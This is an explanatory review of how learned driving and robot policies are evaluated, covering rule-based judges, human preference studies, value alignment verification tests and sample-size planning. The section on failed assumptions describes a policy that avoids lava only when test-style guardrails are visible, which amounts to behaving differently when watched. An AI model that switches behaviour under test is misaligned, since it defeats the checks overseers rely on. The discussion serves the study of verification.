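*DriveJudge* (Sun, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives the vision-language model a narrower task. The model selects the rules relevant to the scene, and ordinary code then computes the scores for those rules. In the example of the stopped van, the model might switch off lane keeping. The car that passes the van would then score 4 / 4 = 1, and the one that waits would score 3.3 / 4 = 0.83, which is the order most people would choose.

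On 862 of the DriveCritic pairs, the larger version of DriveJudge matched the labels 82.8% of the time, compared with 76.3% for DriveCritic and 56.5% for EPDMS. Sun and colleagues describe these labels as drafted by GPT-4 and checked by people, but the DriveCritic paper states that one of its authors labelled the whole test set and that GPT-5 labelled part of the training set. The DriveCritic paper's account is probably correct. Either way, the percentages measure agreement with very few people.

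The choice of pairs matters even more. Sun and colleagues removed 304 pairs that they considered too ambiguous, and the published figures suggest that this biased the test against displacement error. They report that displacement error agreed with the labels in 70.53% of the remaining pairs. Every pair contains the recorded human trajectory, which has a displacement error of zero, so this is the share of pairs in which the human trajectory was preferred (608 of 862). Before the removal, it was 912 of 1,166. If the other labels did not change, the human trajectory was preferred in all 304 of the removed pairs.

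That is also the number of progress-only pairs in which the researcher had preferred the human's slower trajectory. If those were the pairs that Sun and colleagues removed, the faster trajectory is the right answer in every remaining progress-only pair. EPDMS always chooses the faster one there, which would explain why its agreement rose from 41.4% to 56.5%. Removing them would also make the test easier for DriveJudge, since progress is one of its rules.

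Sun and colleagues' second test avoids this problem. They collected recordings in which human drivers had scored badly on at least some rules. Annotators judged the driving reasonable for the circumstances in 84.7% of the 33,577 two-second clips. A low rule score for a human driver was usually a false alarm, at least in recordings chosen for being difficult.

They then used the area under the curve (AUC) to measure how well each method separated reasonable clips from unreasonable ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen reasonable clip scores higher than a randomly chosen unreasonable one, so 50% is chance.

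| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, scoring directly | 48.6% |
| Gemini 3.1, scoring directly | 56.6% |
| EPDMS | 57.7% |
| DriveJudge (larger version) | 78.9% |

GPT-5.4 classified at most 76.7% of the test clips correctly. Calling every clip reasonable would have achieved the same accuracy, because 76.7% of them were reasonable. Newer general models may be better at this, but a developer should test them against human labels before using one as a judge.

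Mistakes about individual scenes matter less when the aim is to compare whole policies. Sun and colleagues scored eight learned policies with both EPDMS and DriveJudge. DriveJudge's scores were all higher, but the ranking was the same except that two policies, whose DriveJudge scores differed by 0.001, swapped places. The two methods share the same underlying rules, so this is not independent confirmation. Still, it suggests that EPDMS can be reasonable for ranking policies, even though it is bad at judging whether a particular manoeuvre was acceptable.

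### Whose driving should the car copy?

So far the human driver's trajectory has served as a fairly good stand-in for what people want, but drivers differ, and a set of recordings mixes their styles. If half the drivers keep a one-second gap to the car in front and half keep three seconds, the policy with the lowest squared error keeps a two-second gap, which none of them chose.

In *Finetuning Generative Trajectory Model with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Li, Ren and colleagues (2025) argue that imitation reproduces average or common behaviour and misses the full range of human preferences. They collect driving in one particular style, such as aggressive overtaking, and fine-tune the policy on it. The fine-tuning reward is still closeness to a recorded path. Displacement error can therefore measure style, provided that somebody has first picked recordings in the style the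 passenger wants.

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether passengers want a car to match recordings of their own driving. Fifteen students drove a 9.6-mile route in a simulator. In a later session, they rode as passengers in the same simulator while the car drove parts of the route in four styles: their own, another participant's, an aggressive one and a defensive one. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the steering so that participants would not recognise their own driving. They measured how defensive each style was using features such as the distance to the car in front and the speed at junctions.

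Nine of the 15 participants preferred a style other than their own on at least one of four driving tasks, and overall people preferred a significantly more defensive style than their own (p = 0.012). On each task, 80% to 93% preferred the style they believed was closest to their own, but 46% to 67% misidentified their own style. One participant, after being driven in their own style, said "we gave a lot of room, more than I would have probably".

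The p-value is probably too small, because the test treated about 60 data points from only 15 people as independent. The preference was significant in only two of the four tasks, and it went the other way in a lane-changing task, partly because several participants had driven more cautiously than even the defensive car. The participants were young, used a simulator that did not move, and could choose only from the styles on offer. The misidentification is harder to dismiss, although its cause is unclear. People may want a car that drives as they believe they do, or they may see driving they like and assume it is theirs.

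If the result holds for real cars, an owner could have a policy that copies their driving perfectly, with a displacement error of zero, and still prefer to ride with a different one. More demonstrations would not help, since they would only show more precisely how the owner drives. Asking people to describe their own style would also be unreliable. Basu and colleagues conclude that learners need other kinds of guidance. Comparisons between finished trajectories are an obvious candidate, because people make them from the passenger's point of view. The result does not count against imitation for basic skills such as staying on the road, where people drive much as they want to be driven.

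### Policies trained with a person involved

None of the driving in these studies came from an interactive learner. Codevilla and colleagues and Aich and colleagues trained their models on recordings made in advance. So did the entrants to Waymo's competition whose methods Xu and colleagues describe, though some added reinforcement learning afterwards. In DriveCritic, people compared trajectories from human drivers and a fixed library, and Basu and colleagues' participants rode in cars that replayed human driving.

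The faults in the scores also affect policies trained interactively. Displacement error still counts any departure from the recorded path as a mistake, and a lane-keeping rule still penalises passing a stopped van. The correlations between open-loop error and closed-loop driving are less likely to carry over. A learner that has practised recovering from its own mistakes should suffer less from a small error, so two policies with the same prediction error could differ even more in how they drive.

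On the other hand, interactive training produces better data for an open-loop test. In Codevilla and colleagues' experiment, squared error became twice as good a predictor once the recordings included views from a car pointing the wrong way, and an interactive learner gets into such situations by itself. A developer could hold out some of the person's corrections from training and measure the prediction error on them. The test would still miss mistakes that only the latest version of the policy makes, and it would cover little ordinary driving if the person had taken over only in emergencies.

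Corrections might also help with driving style, since someone who supervises a car experiences its driving much as a passenger does. But they could push a policy too far, as they did when HACO learned to yield too often.

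## Can a short test show that a policy matches a person's values?

Examiners license human drivers after watching them drive for well under an hour. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021) looked for something similar for learned policies: the fewest questions that separate the learners a person would accept from the rest. They count a learner as aligned if its regret under the person's reward function is at most a tolerated amount ε, wherever it starts:

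best value from s − learner's value from s ≤ ε, for every state s

At ε = 0, the learner must do as well as the best policy from every state. The hasty policy in the gridworld with two penalty cells would fail because of its regret from B1. A tester can pass a misaligned learner (a false positive) or fail an aligned one (a false negative).

How the tester writes the questions depends on whether the person's values are explicit or implicit. Somebody can write down explicit values as a reward function, so a program can work out the questions and the right answers. Implicit values show only in what the person chooses, so the tester has to collect choices first and build the test from them. Values are usually implicit. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) describes writing a reward function that matches a person's preferences as largely a job for experts, and even they tend to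 work by trial and error.

Many of the questions are comparisons, like the ones learners ask while they are training, but here the learner has to answer them.

### Cutting away half of the weights

Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of features, and φ(A) lists how much of each feature trajectory A contains. A learner with weights w prefers A to B if

w · (φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0

With two features, every possible pair of weights is a point on a sheet of paper, and the pairs that satisfy the inequality lie on one side of a straight line through the origin. With more features, the line becomes a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent, which still cuts the space in half. Each time the learner gives the person's answer, the tester can rule out half of all possible weights.

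If the person's values are explicit, the tester can write an inequality for each pair of a best action and a worse one in each state. Brown, Schneider and colleagues call the set of reward weights that satisfy all these inequalities the aligned reward polytope. A learner whose weights lie inside it will choose only policies that the person also considers best, even if its weights differ from the person's. Ellis and colleagues use a similar idea in training, where further questions stop being useful once all the remaining reward functions rank trajectories the same way.

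Most of the inequalities are redundant because others imply them, just as being over 1.80 metres tall implies being over 1.70. The tester can remove the redundant ones and ask only about the few that form the edges of the region.

### Two questions for an island

Brown, Schneider and colleagues give the example of an island gridworld where the person's reward is +50 for the goal, −1 for land and −50 for water. Two comparisons are enough to verify a learner there. The learner must prefer reaching the goal to crossing more land, and crossing land to crossing water.

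A smaller island with the same rewards shows where the two constraints come from. The learner collects the reward of each cell it enters, with no discount on later rewards, and the run ends at the goal.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | water | water | water |
| **B** | land | land | goal |

Start at B2. The learner can step onto the goal, or it can walk back to B1, return to B2 and then step onto the goal. The person values these paths at 50 and 48. A learner that agrees must have weights for which

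goal > land + land + goal, so land < 0

Now start at A2, in the water. The learner can reach the goal through B2, which is land, or through A3, which is water. The person values these paths at 49 and 0. Agreeing requires

land + goal > water + goal, so land > water

Together, the constraints amount to water < land < 0. No other checks are needed on this island because, from every cell, one of the shortest routes to the goal enters no further water, and any route that is longer or enters more water scores lower. The weight on the goal cancels out because every finished run includes it once, but it would matter if later rewards counted for less.

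A learner with weights of 50, −1 and −2 passes this test, and it should, because it behaves as the person wants on this island. But on another island, it might have to choose between swimming across one water cell and walking over five land cells. It would swim, since −2 is better than −5, but the person would want it to walk, since they would rather lose 5 points than 50. The result therefore holds only for the environment that the tester used to work out the constraints.

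### Asking only for actions

A policy trained by behaviour cloning or HG-DAgger has no reward function, so a tester cannot use it to compare the value of two trajectories. The tester can still treat the policy as a black box and check what it does in chosen states. To be certain that it matches a person's values, they would have to check every state, which Karnan (2024), in *Aligning Robot Navigation Behaviors with Human Intentions and Preferences*, calls expensive and often impossible.

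Even a learner that maximises a reward can pass the test by luck. Suppose one cannot tell land from water and gives both a weight of −1. At B2 it steps onto the goal. At A2 it rates the two routes equally, so it may well choose the one over land. It has then acted correctly in both states that produced the constraints. When it starts a run from A1, it is again indifferent, and if it moves through water to A2 instead of stepping onto land, its regret is 49. If the tester had made it compare the two paths from A2, it would have rated them equal and failed.

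Since no short list of actions gives certainty, testers choose states by rules of thumb. Brown, Schneider and colleagues compared three:

- Critical states are those where the best action is much better than the average of all the available actions. The tester decides how large the gap has to be.
- Machine teaching works out which demonstrations would best teach the person's reward function to a learner. The tester then asks about the states along those demonstrations.
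- The reduced set of constraints keeps only the inequalities that form the edges of the region, and the tester asks about the states they came from.

The gridworld with two penalty cells shows how differently these can turn out. Suppose the person is careful, so that moving onto a penalty cell loses 10 points and any other move loses 1. A learner that moves into a wall stays where it is, which counts as another move onto the same cell. The constraints reduce to requiring that ordinary moves lose points and that a penalty cell lose more than three times as much as an ordinary move. The second constraint comes from B2, where a careful learner leaves by the edge in four ordinary moves and a hasty one goes straight through the other penalty cell.

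| Rule for choosing states | States asked about | Questions | Hasty learner | Policy that moves at random passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical states, gap of at least 3 | B3, A2, A3, C2, C3 | 5 | Can pass | 1 time in 1,024 |
| Critical states, gap of at least 2.5 | The same and B1 | 6 | Fails | 1 time in 2,048 |
| Machine teaching | B2, A2, A3, A4 | 4 | Fails | 1 time in 128 |
| Reduced set of constraints | B2, A4 | 2 | Fails | 1 time in 8 |

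The five-question test misses the hasty learner if that learner prefers the edge whenever two routes are equally short. The gap at B1 is only 2.5 because the calculation assumes that the learner makes one bad move and then behaves perfectly. Under that assumption, a learner that steps from B1 onto the first penalty cell loses 9 points, although a hasty learner would carry on and lose 16.

For learners that maximise some reward over these features, the two questions from the reduced constraints are a better test than the five about critical states. But if a policy doesn't maximise any such reward, the two-question test is by far the easiest to pass by accident. So the most efficient test depends most on the assumption that the learner is rational.

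Panigrahi and Patnaik (2022) rebuilt the gridworld tests from scratch in *[Re] Value Alignment Verification*, adding more actions and rewards that are not simple weighted sums. They found that several of the algorithms and heuristics had high accuracy and few false positives or false negatives. These results support the method in small worlds, where the experimenter writes both the person's values and the learner's.

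### Six questions for a driver

Brown, Schneider and colleagues also tried the harder case of implicit values in a driving simulator with continuous controls. They elicited preferences between trajectories, turned the answers into constraints, filtered them and used the rest as a test. With simulated preferences, the best tests were 100% accurate, and one of them had only six questions. Eliciting more than 50 preferences brought little further gain, perhaps because most later answers repeated constraints set by earlier ones.

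A pilot with real human labels reached 72%.

Mistaken answers are the most obvious explanation. If someone answers 50 comparisons and is wrong 10% of the time, the chance that all 50 constraints are correct is about 0.5%. Removing redundant constraints makes the problem worse. Suppose the test only needs to find how many seconds of delay a passenger would accept to avoid one hard brake, and the true figure is 5. The passenger accepts delays of 1, 2 and 3 seconds and refuses delays of 9 and 12. These answers reduce to two constraints, that the figure is more than 3 and that it is less than 9.

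Suppose the passenger also accepts a delay of 7 seconds by mistake. The resulting constraint, "more than 7", makes all the correct lower limits redundant, so the tester discards them and keeps the mistaken one. The new test fails a learner with a figure of 5 and passes one with a figure of 8. If the passenger had mistakenly accepted 10 seconds instead, no figure could have satisfied all the constraints, and the tester would have noticed that something was wrong.

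*Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) addresses this problem for learning. Its method makes each cut with a batch of answers instead of a single one, to try to find the person's reward function even when an unknown number of the answers are false. A tester could build a test the same way, but the region would be larger, so the test would produce more false positives.

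The simulated person's reward was also made of the same features as the test. A real person may care about something that none of the features capture, or may judge a short clip by where it is heading as well as by what happens in it, as Knox and colleagues found. The constraints would then be wrong even if the person made no mistakes.

Some of the missing 28% might come from mistakes in deciding which learners ought to pass, rather than from the test. With a simulated person, the experimenter knows the true weights and can tell which learners ought to pass. Nobody knows a real person's weights, so that decision, like the test, has to rely on the person's own judgements.

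Accuracy is also hard to interpret without knowing what share of the learners were misaligned. If 72% were, a tester who failed every learner would be 72% accurate. The pilot result is therefore a weak estimate of how well such a test would work, but it is a good reason not to expect 100% accuracy outside simulation. An easy way to narrow down why accuracy fell short would be to give the same person the same comparisons twice. Frequent contradictions would mean that mistakes explain much of the gap, but if the person hardly ever contradicted themselves, the features or the model of how people choose would be the more likely cause.

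### Two environments instead of all of them

A learner that passes a test in one environment may fail in another, so a tester would like a result that holds in every environment. Brown, Schneider and colleagues proved that, in principle, two test environments can be enough to verify alignment across an infinite set of environments. Their proof assumes an idealised tester who knows the person's reward function and can build any environment.

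The island rewards show how so few could be enough. Suppose the learner stays for ever in the cell where it ends up and collects that cell's reward at every step. It is on land, where the reward is −1 a step, and the tester offers it a gamble between the goal for ever (+50 a step) and water for ever (−50 a step). With a 49% chance of the goal, the gamble is worth 0.49 × 50 − 0.51 × 50 = −1 a step, the same as staying.

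| Environment | Chance of the goal | Value of the gamble per step | What the person would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | 0 | Gamble |
| Two | 48% | −2 | Stay |

A learner that gambles in the first environment and stays in the second must value land at between 48% and 50% of the way from water to the goal. A learner with no preferences could also behave this way by chance, so the tester has to exclude that case. The tester can determine the value of land as precisely as they wish by bringing the two probabilities closer together. The learner with weights of 50, −1 and −2 values land at only about 2% of the way from water to the goal. It would correctly accept the first gamble, but it values the second at about 23 points a step, so it would gamble there too and fail the test.

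With more kinds of state, the tester can still use only two environments by putting a suitable gamble in each state. The learner's relative values for all states are then almost the same as the person's, and the learner will behave almost as well as the person could want under any rules of movement. But each environment may now contain thousands of choices, and the tester has to look at all of them, so a test with only two environments can still be long.

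The theorem is striking, but nobody could apply it to a real car, because a tester cannot offer the car a lottery between an eternity in its best state and an eternity in its worst. A tester could offer that lottery in a simulator, but would need the person's exact reward for every state, and anyone who had that would have little need for learning from demonstrations.

### When an assumption fails

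The guarantee for comparison tests depends on three assumptions: the learner maximises some reward function, that function uses the same features as the tester's, and the learner answers truthfully.

The rationality assumption makes a short test possible because it lets the tester infer the learner's choices in other states from its choice in one. Without it, a right answer about B2 shows only what the policy does in B2. The tester could instead sample states at random, but to be 95% confident that a policy chooses badly in fewer than 1% of states, they would need correct answers in 299 of them. Even then, the remaining 1% could include the states where a mistake is fatal. The short test needs only six questions because it assumes rationality, and many learned policies do not meet that assumption. Policies that copy actions directly were never trained to maximise a reward, and those that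 were usually maximise it only approximately.

When the learner and the tester use different features, whether the test reveals the mismatch depends on who lacks the feature. A learner that cannot tell land from water fails questions that compare them, so the tester catches it. It is much harder to catch a learner that values something the tester has not thought of. Suppose the learner gains 10 points each time it enters a cell with flowers. If no flowers appear in the test, it gives the same answers as the person. On an island with flowers, it keeps walking among them and never reaches the goal. This is the reverse of the missing-feature problem in training, and adding more questions without flowers would not reveal it.

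The truthfulness assumption matters because a comparison tests what the learner reports, while its actions depend on what it computes when it runs. The assumption is reasonable for a program that reads its answers directly from its own reward function. The test can mislead when the learner's behaviour depends on something that differs between the test and ordinary use.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, gives a simple example. In his 10 × 10 gridworld, learners have to reach a goal without falling into lava. In all 1,000 test layouts, blue guardrails surround the bridge. In ordinary use the guardrails are there only half the time. One policy avoids the lava everywhere, and another follows the safe path if it sees guardrails and otherwise takes a shortcut. He ran each policy 100,000 times under both conditions:

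| Policy | Failures in the test | Failures in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Avoids lava if it sees guardrails | 0.008% | 48.4% |

The dangerous policy did very slightly better in the test. Another 100,000 test runs would not have exposed it, since every layout had guardrails. Santos-Grueiro proves that, in general, a pass in such cases shows only that the learner is one of the policies that behave well under test conditions. The proof is short because its conclusion is close to its assumption that some policies agree in the test and differ elsewhere, but it is useful for defining exactly what the tester has learned.

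A policy can behave differently during a test without any intent to deceive. A car trained only with an attentive supervisor in the driving seat might learn to respond to some sign of the supervisor's presence, and no test with the supervisor on board would reveal it. Santos-Grueiro notes that such fragility and deliberate switching of behavior look identical during the test.

He also derives a limit on how far behaviour can differ between the test and ordinary use:

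difference in behaviour ≤ √(2 × information)

The difference is the largest gap in the probability of any set of actions. The information is how much the learner's observations reveal about whether it is being tested, in nats. If guardrails are the only clue, the information is about 0.22 and the limit is 0.66, so the observed gap of 48 percentage points is well below the limit. If the observations revealed nothing, the limit would be zero. It therefore helps to make the test look like ordinary use, for instance by taking its states from everyday runs. But a short test needs informative states, and the most informative ones are often unusual, such as the middle of a penalty cell.

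*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) argues that no universal test of alignment can be sound (it never passes a misaligned system), complete (it passes every aligned one) and fast enough to use. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) reports that finite observations cannot generally certify alignment over an unlimited range of inputs, but accepts that restricted systems may be easy to verify. The island test is sound, complete and quick because it is restricted in this way: the tester limits in advance what kind of learner can take it. These results don't refute the island test, but they suggest that removing its restrictions would mean giving up soundness, completeness or speed.

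### From pass or fail to other checks

A pass or fail result also doesn't show how far a learner is from passing. Muslimani and colleagues criticise the test for this and for defining alignment only by the best policies. Two reward functions can lead to the same finished policy but rank mediocre behaviour very differently, which matters if the learner acts in the real world while it trains. On the small island, a learner with weights of 50, −1 and −2 ends up with the right policy, but during training its reward gives it little reason to keep its mistakes on land. The agreement score that Muslimani and colleagues propose is graded and would show this difference if the person had ranked bad trajectories as well as good ones. However, the score cannot certify alignment, which the driver's test can do when its assumptions hold.

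Karnan discusses the driver's test as the formal statement of the problem, but says that designing new ways to verify alignment is outside his scope. Instead, he evaluates each of his real robots differently. For a robot that learned a patrol route from a person's video, he measured the Hausdorff distance, which is the furthest that either path strays from the other. For robots that cross rough ground, he counted a run as successful if the robot kept to the operator's ranking of terrains, such as pavement over grass over bushes. One of his methods succeeded in all five runs in every environment.

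The terrain check resembles the island test, since its ranking amounts to two inequalities, but Karnan judged the robots' preferences from where they drove. This method doesn't require truthful answers or a readable reward function, but each run tests only the choices that the route offers. For robots moving among pedestrians, where good behaviour depends partly on manners, he asked participants to rate how safe and considerate the robot had been instead of using distances or rankings.

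## How should people be asked to judge a policy?

Live judgement by people is slow and expensive, so evaluators want a cheaper method that ranks policies in the same order. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022) compared three candidate methods at DeepMind. The learners had trained largely by behaviour cloning in the Playhouse, a simulated house with furniture and movable objects. In live evaluation, a person in the same house spends five minutes giving the learner instructions or asking it questions, and judges how it does.

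| Method | What it measures | Rank correlation with live evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Log probability | How much probability the policy gives to people's recorded actions | 0.46 |
| Scripted tasks | Success on tasks that a program sets and scores | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | Share of recorded continuations that people mark as successful | 0.81 |

Log probability, like steering error in driving, is an average over all steps, so it barely reflects the few that matter, such as the moment when the learner has to grasp something. Scripted tasks do measure behaviour, but somebody has to program what counts as success, such as how high the learner must lift an object. Open-ended questions are very hard to script.

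The reported correlations don't firmly establish the order of the three methods. Judging by the p-values, the team compared about 20 learners. With that few, a correlation of 0.81 is compatible with a true value between roughly 0.56 and 0.92, and one of 0.64 with a true value between 0.27 and 0.85. Many of the learners were also variants of one model, and some had obvious handicaps, such as having no vision, which makes them easy to rank. The test suite is also the only one of the three methods that uses human judges.

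### Rating recorded continuations

The Standardised Test Suite works as follows:

1. Researchers pick scenarios from recordings of one person instructing another, leaving out any recording used in training. The DeepMind team chose 160, ten for each of 16 kinds of request, and made sure that some were easy and some hard.
2. Software replays the beginning of a scenario and makes the learner take the same actions as the person in the recording.
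3. At a set point, such as just after the instruction, the learner takes over and acts alone for a fixed time.
4. The software records this continuation. It runs each scenario ten times, which gives 1,600 clips per policy.
5. People watch the clips and mark the first moment at which the learner succeeds or fails.
6. The policy's score is the share of clips marked as successes.

Live evaluation took about 2,200 five-minute episodes per policy, or more than 180 hours of play. Rating video clips was over six times faster, because viewers could skip through them and didn't have to think up instructions. With clips, the team could evaluate 5.5 times as many policies per month with 25% fewer annotators. It could also test policies too slow for live evaluation, including its best one.

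The method needs software that can restore the house to exactly the state in the recording, which is rarely possible in a real kitchen. The person who gave the instruction is absent after the takeover, so the test cannot cover conversation or handing over an object. The learner also starts from a situation that a person reached, so the test does not show whether it would have got into trouble in the first minute, as policies that copy recordings often do.

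An overall score can also hide differences between tasks. The learner without vision did reasonably well at answering questions, probably by guessing common answers, but failed almost completely at following instructions.

### How judges go wrong

Agreement with live evaluation is useful only to the extent that live evaluation is reliable. Abramson and colleagues found that people gave somewhat easier instructions to less competent learners, which makes weak policies look better than they are. Scores also varied between people and between sessions with the same person.

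Judges of recorded clips also make mistakes. On reference clips with known answers, the annotators' balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on successes and on failures) was close to 90%. If they are right 90% of the time on both, a policy that succeeds in 80% of runs will score 74%, and one that succeeds in 70% will score 66%. The policies are still ranked correctly, but the gap between them shrinks from 10 percentage points to 8.

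When people took the learner's place in the scenarios, they scored only about 73% on average, although experts came close to 100%. The researchers reviewed 100 of the attempts that annotators had marked as failures:

| Source of the problem | Clips |
|---|---|
| Player made no attempt | 25 |
| Player was imprecise | 19 |
| Player ran out of time | 13 |
| Player could not work the controls | 2 |
| Annotator was very strict | 15 |
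| Attempt was ambiguous, for example because of an object's colour | 15 |
| Annotator marked a success as a failure | 11 |

Of the 100 failures, 41 had more to do with the judging than with the playing. A learner that scores 73% has matched the average person, but that score partly reflects how strict the annotators were.

Using several annotators per clip would remove many of the slips. If each annotator is right 90% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority of three is right 97% of the time. Extra annotators would help much less with strictness and ambiguity, because all three would apply the same vague standard.

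Researchers can fix vague standards by writing down what counts as success before the first run. In *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science*, Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues (2024) recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, hesitate, and then put the cup down so that it tipped over. Two of them called the run a failure and a third called it a success. They recommend that the person who designed the behaviour write the criteria and that somebody else apply them, since a newcomer is more likely to notice what the criteria leave out.

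### Making the comparison fair

Kress-Gazit and colleagues also recommend matching the starting conditions, alternating between policies within one session, and not telling the evaluator which policy is running. They tested two shirt-folding policies, running each five times from each of five starting positions, and the success rates were 72% and 80%. Both policies always succeeded from three of the positions and mostly failed from another, so if each had faced a different mix of positions, either could have come out well ahead.

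After someone reorganised the laboratory, the researchers tested the first policy again from four of the same positions. It had succeeded in 13 of 20 runs before the change but failed in all eight runs after it. If they had tested one policy before the reorganisation and the other after it, they would probably have attributed the difference in results to the policies.

Random order matters for ratings too, because people get tired and judge each policy against the ones they have just seen. Collecting ratings in a later session also keeps them from reflecting how long each policy took to teach, which may have affected the ratings in the eleven-person study by Trinh and colleagues.

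Researchers can give judges fixed scenarios or let them make up their own. Fixed scenarios make scores comparable, but a developer can tune a policy to them. In *RoboArena* (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025), judges at seven universities set up whatever scene and task they liked for a robot arm, then ran two anonymous policies from closely matched starting positions. They scored each policy's progress from 0 to 100, said which policy they preferred, and explained why.

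A standard way of turning such choices into a ranking is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each policy a strength θ:

probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + exp(θ_B − θ_A))

This is the Boltzmann model for two options, with strength in place of reward. Atreya and colleagues extended it to allow for tasks of different difficulty, since a task too hard for both policies gives little evidence of which is better. They collected 612 comparisons. On each task, the evaluators also ran the five policies not being compared, and all seven were ranked by their average progress over 4,284 runs to provide a reference. The ranking based on the evaluators' choices was closer to this reference than the ranking from a conventional test with 17 fixed tasks, and about 100 comparisons were enough to produce a good ranking.

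Part of that advantage came from the study design, because the reference ranking was based on the same tasks as the comparisons, while the conventional test used different ones. Letting evaluators choose tasks also makes it hard to find out why a policy fails, since they rarely change one thing at a time. *RoboColosseum* (2026) repeats this criticism and adds that RoboArena used only one type of robot.

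A sensible compromise is to use fixed scenarios for the main comparison and let judges add a few of their own. Some of the fixed scenarios should differ from anything in training.

### What to ask, and whom

In 11% of RoboArena's comparisons, the evaluator's preference did not match the progress scores. In most of the published examples, both policies got equally far, but one was sluggish, succeeded only after several attempts, or kept grabbing a cup after putting it down. A preference can therefore capture differences that a success score misses, but only an absolute rating can show whether either policy is good enough, so it is worth collecting both.

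Task success and match to intent also need separate questions. Zhou, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *The Imitator Game*, ask both about robots that watch a video of a person doing a task and then have to do it themselves. There are four levels of difficulty:

- **L0:** the robot has the same objects in the same places.
- **L1:** the objects are the same but somebody has moved them.
- **L2:** the robot has different objects of the same kind, such as a mug instead of a cup.
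- **L3:** the robot has to achieve the purpose in another way, such as hammering in a nail with a stone.

Judges watch the person's video beside two anonymous runs in random order, without knowing the level. They say whether each robot completed the task fully, partly or not at all, rate how well it imitated the person from 0 to 10, and choose the better run. On real robots, the average success rate of four policies adapted to new tasks was 42% at L0 and L1, 39% at L2 and 29% at L3. The average imitation rating fell from 6.3 at L0 to 5.6 at L3.

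In simulation, a program also scored success, and its success rates had a correlation of 0.86 with those based on people's verdicts. This correlation supports using the program to compare policies on these tasks, but it is weaker evidence about the program's verdicts on individual runs. There was no such program for the real robots.

As a control, the researchers also showed some policies a video of an unrelated task and left the robot's surroundings unchanged. One policy's success rate fell from 81% to 30%. The remaining 30% is probably due to the surroundings, which often reveal the task, so a success does not prove that the policy learned what to do from the person.

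Ten volunteers made all 20,000 comparisons, with one person judging each, and Zhou and colleagues do not yet report how well the volunteers agreed. They state that different people judged each run three to five times, but the published totals do not fit this. The 15,000 comparisons in simulation, at two runs each, could cover at most 30,000 runs, but the study lists 36,000.

Agreement should be measured against what chance would produce. If two judges each pass 90% of runs at random, they agree 82% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

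kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Two such judges who agree on 85% of runs have a kappa of only 0.17, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Low agreement about whether a plate is in the rack suggests bad criteria, but when judges disagree about driving style, they may only want different things, and averaging their ratings hides that difference.

Who should judge a policy depends on what is being judged. Kress-Gazit and colleagues want the evaluator to be someone other than the demonstrator, because demonstrators know how to arrange a scene so that the robot succeeds. That is right for judging task success, but it would be a mistake for judging match to intent, since nobody else knows what the demonstrator meant. The judges in *The Imitator Game* had to guess the purpose from the video, just as the robot did. The person in the video might have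 disagreed with them at L3, where a robot might serve matcha because there is no tea. The simplest solution is to have an outsider score success and the demonstrator rate the match to intent, using clips that somebody else has prepared.

### How many people and how many runs

Sample sizes depend on the smallest difference worth detecting. The usual convention is a 5% significance level and 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. When the same people rate two policies,

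number of people = 7.85 × (standard deviation of the differences / difference to detect)²

The constant, about 7.85, is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. If the difference between each person's two ratings has a standard deviation of 1 point, detecting an average difference of 0.3 points takes 7.85 / 0.3², or about 87 people. With that spread, a study of eleven people could reliably detect only average differences of about 0.9 points or more.

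For success rates p₁ and p₂,

runs per policy = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Difference to detect | Data needed |
|---|---|
| 0.3 points between paired ratings | 87 people |
| 70% of people prefer one policy | 47 people, one choice each |
| 60% of people prefer one policy | 194 people, one choice each |
| 80% against 60% success | 79 runs per policy |
| 80% against 70% success | 290 runs per policy |
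| 80% against 75% success | 1,090 runs per policy |

These figures assume that the judges make no mistakes. If they are right 90% of the time, the evaluator has to tell 74% from 66%, which takes about 510 runs instead of 290.

Repeated judgements by one person provide less information than the same number from different people. Suppose 20 people each choose ten times between the same two policies, and the correlation between choices by the same person is 0.3. The 200 choices then provide about as much information as 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.3) = 54 independent choices.

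Robot experiments are usually far smaller than this. Kress-Gazit and colleagues give the example of two pancake-flipping policies, one of which succeeded in 15 of 18 runs (83%) and the other in 11 of 17 (65%). If every success rate was equally likely beforehand, there is still an 11% probability that the second policy is better.

When runs are scarce, an evaluator can learn more from each one by scoring every stage of the task. A third pancake policy succeeded in only 4 of 23 runs, but it flipped the pancake every time and usually failed at picking it up afterwards. In another comparison, two policies put an energy bar on a tray in 13 and 14 of 20 runs. One policy's failures were mostly missed grasps or drops, while the other always picked the bar up but sometimes put it in the wrong place. A person working beside them might well prefer one to the other despite their similar success rates.

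### Stopping early

Testing after every few runs and stopping once the result is significant increases the risk of a false positive. If two policies are equally good and the evaluator tests at the 5% level ten times as the data come in, the chance of at least one significant result is about 19%. Evaluators may be tempted to test this way because they seldom know in advance how large the difference between the policies is.

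Snyder, Hancock and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?*, offer a test called STEP that lets the evaluator check the results repeatedly. The evaluator first sets the permitted chance of a false alarm and the largest number of runs they are willing to do. STEP spreads the permitted risk evenly over the possible stopping points, so with a limit of 5% and at most 500 runs per policy, each pair of runs adds 0.01%. A program then works out whether to stop or continue for every possible pair of success counts at every stage. After each pair of runs, the evaluator only has to look up the answer.

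In simulated trials, STEP needed up to 32% fewer runs than other sequential tests. With real robots, the savings depended on the size of the difference:

| Task | Success rates | Runs per policy before a decision |
|---|---|---|
| Folding a towel | 56% and 92% | 19 to 23, depending on the maximum set |
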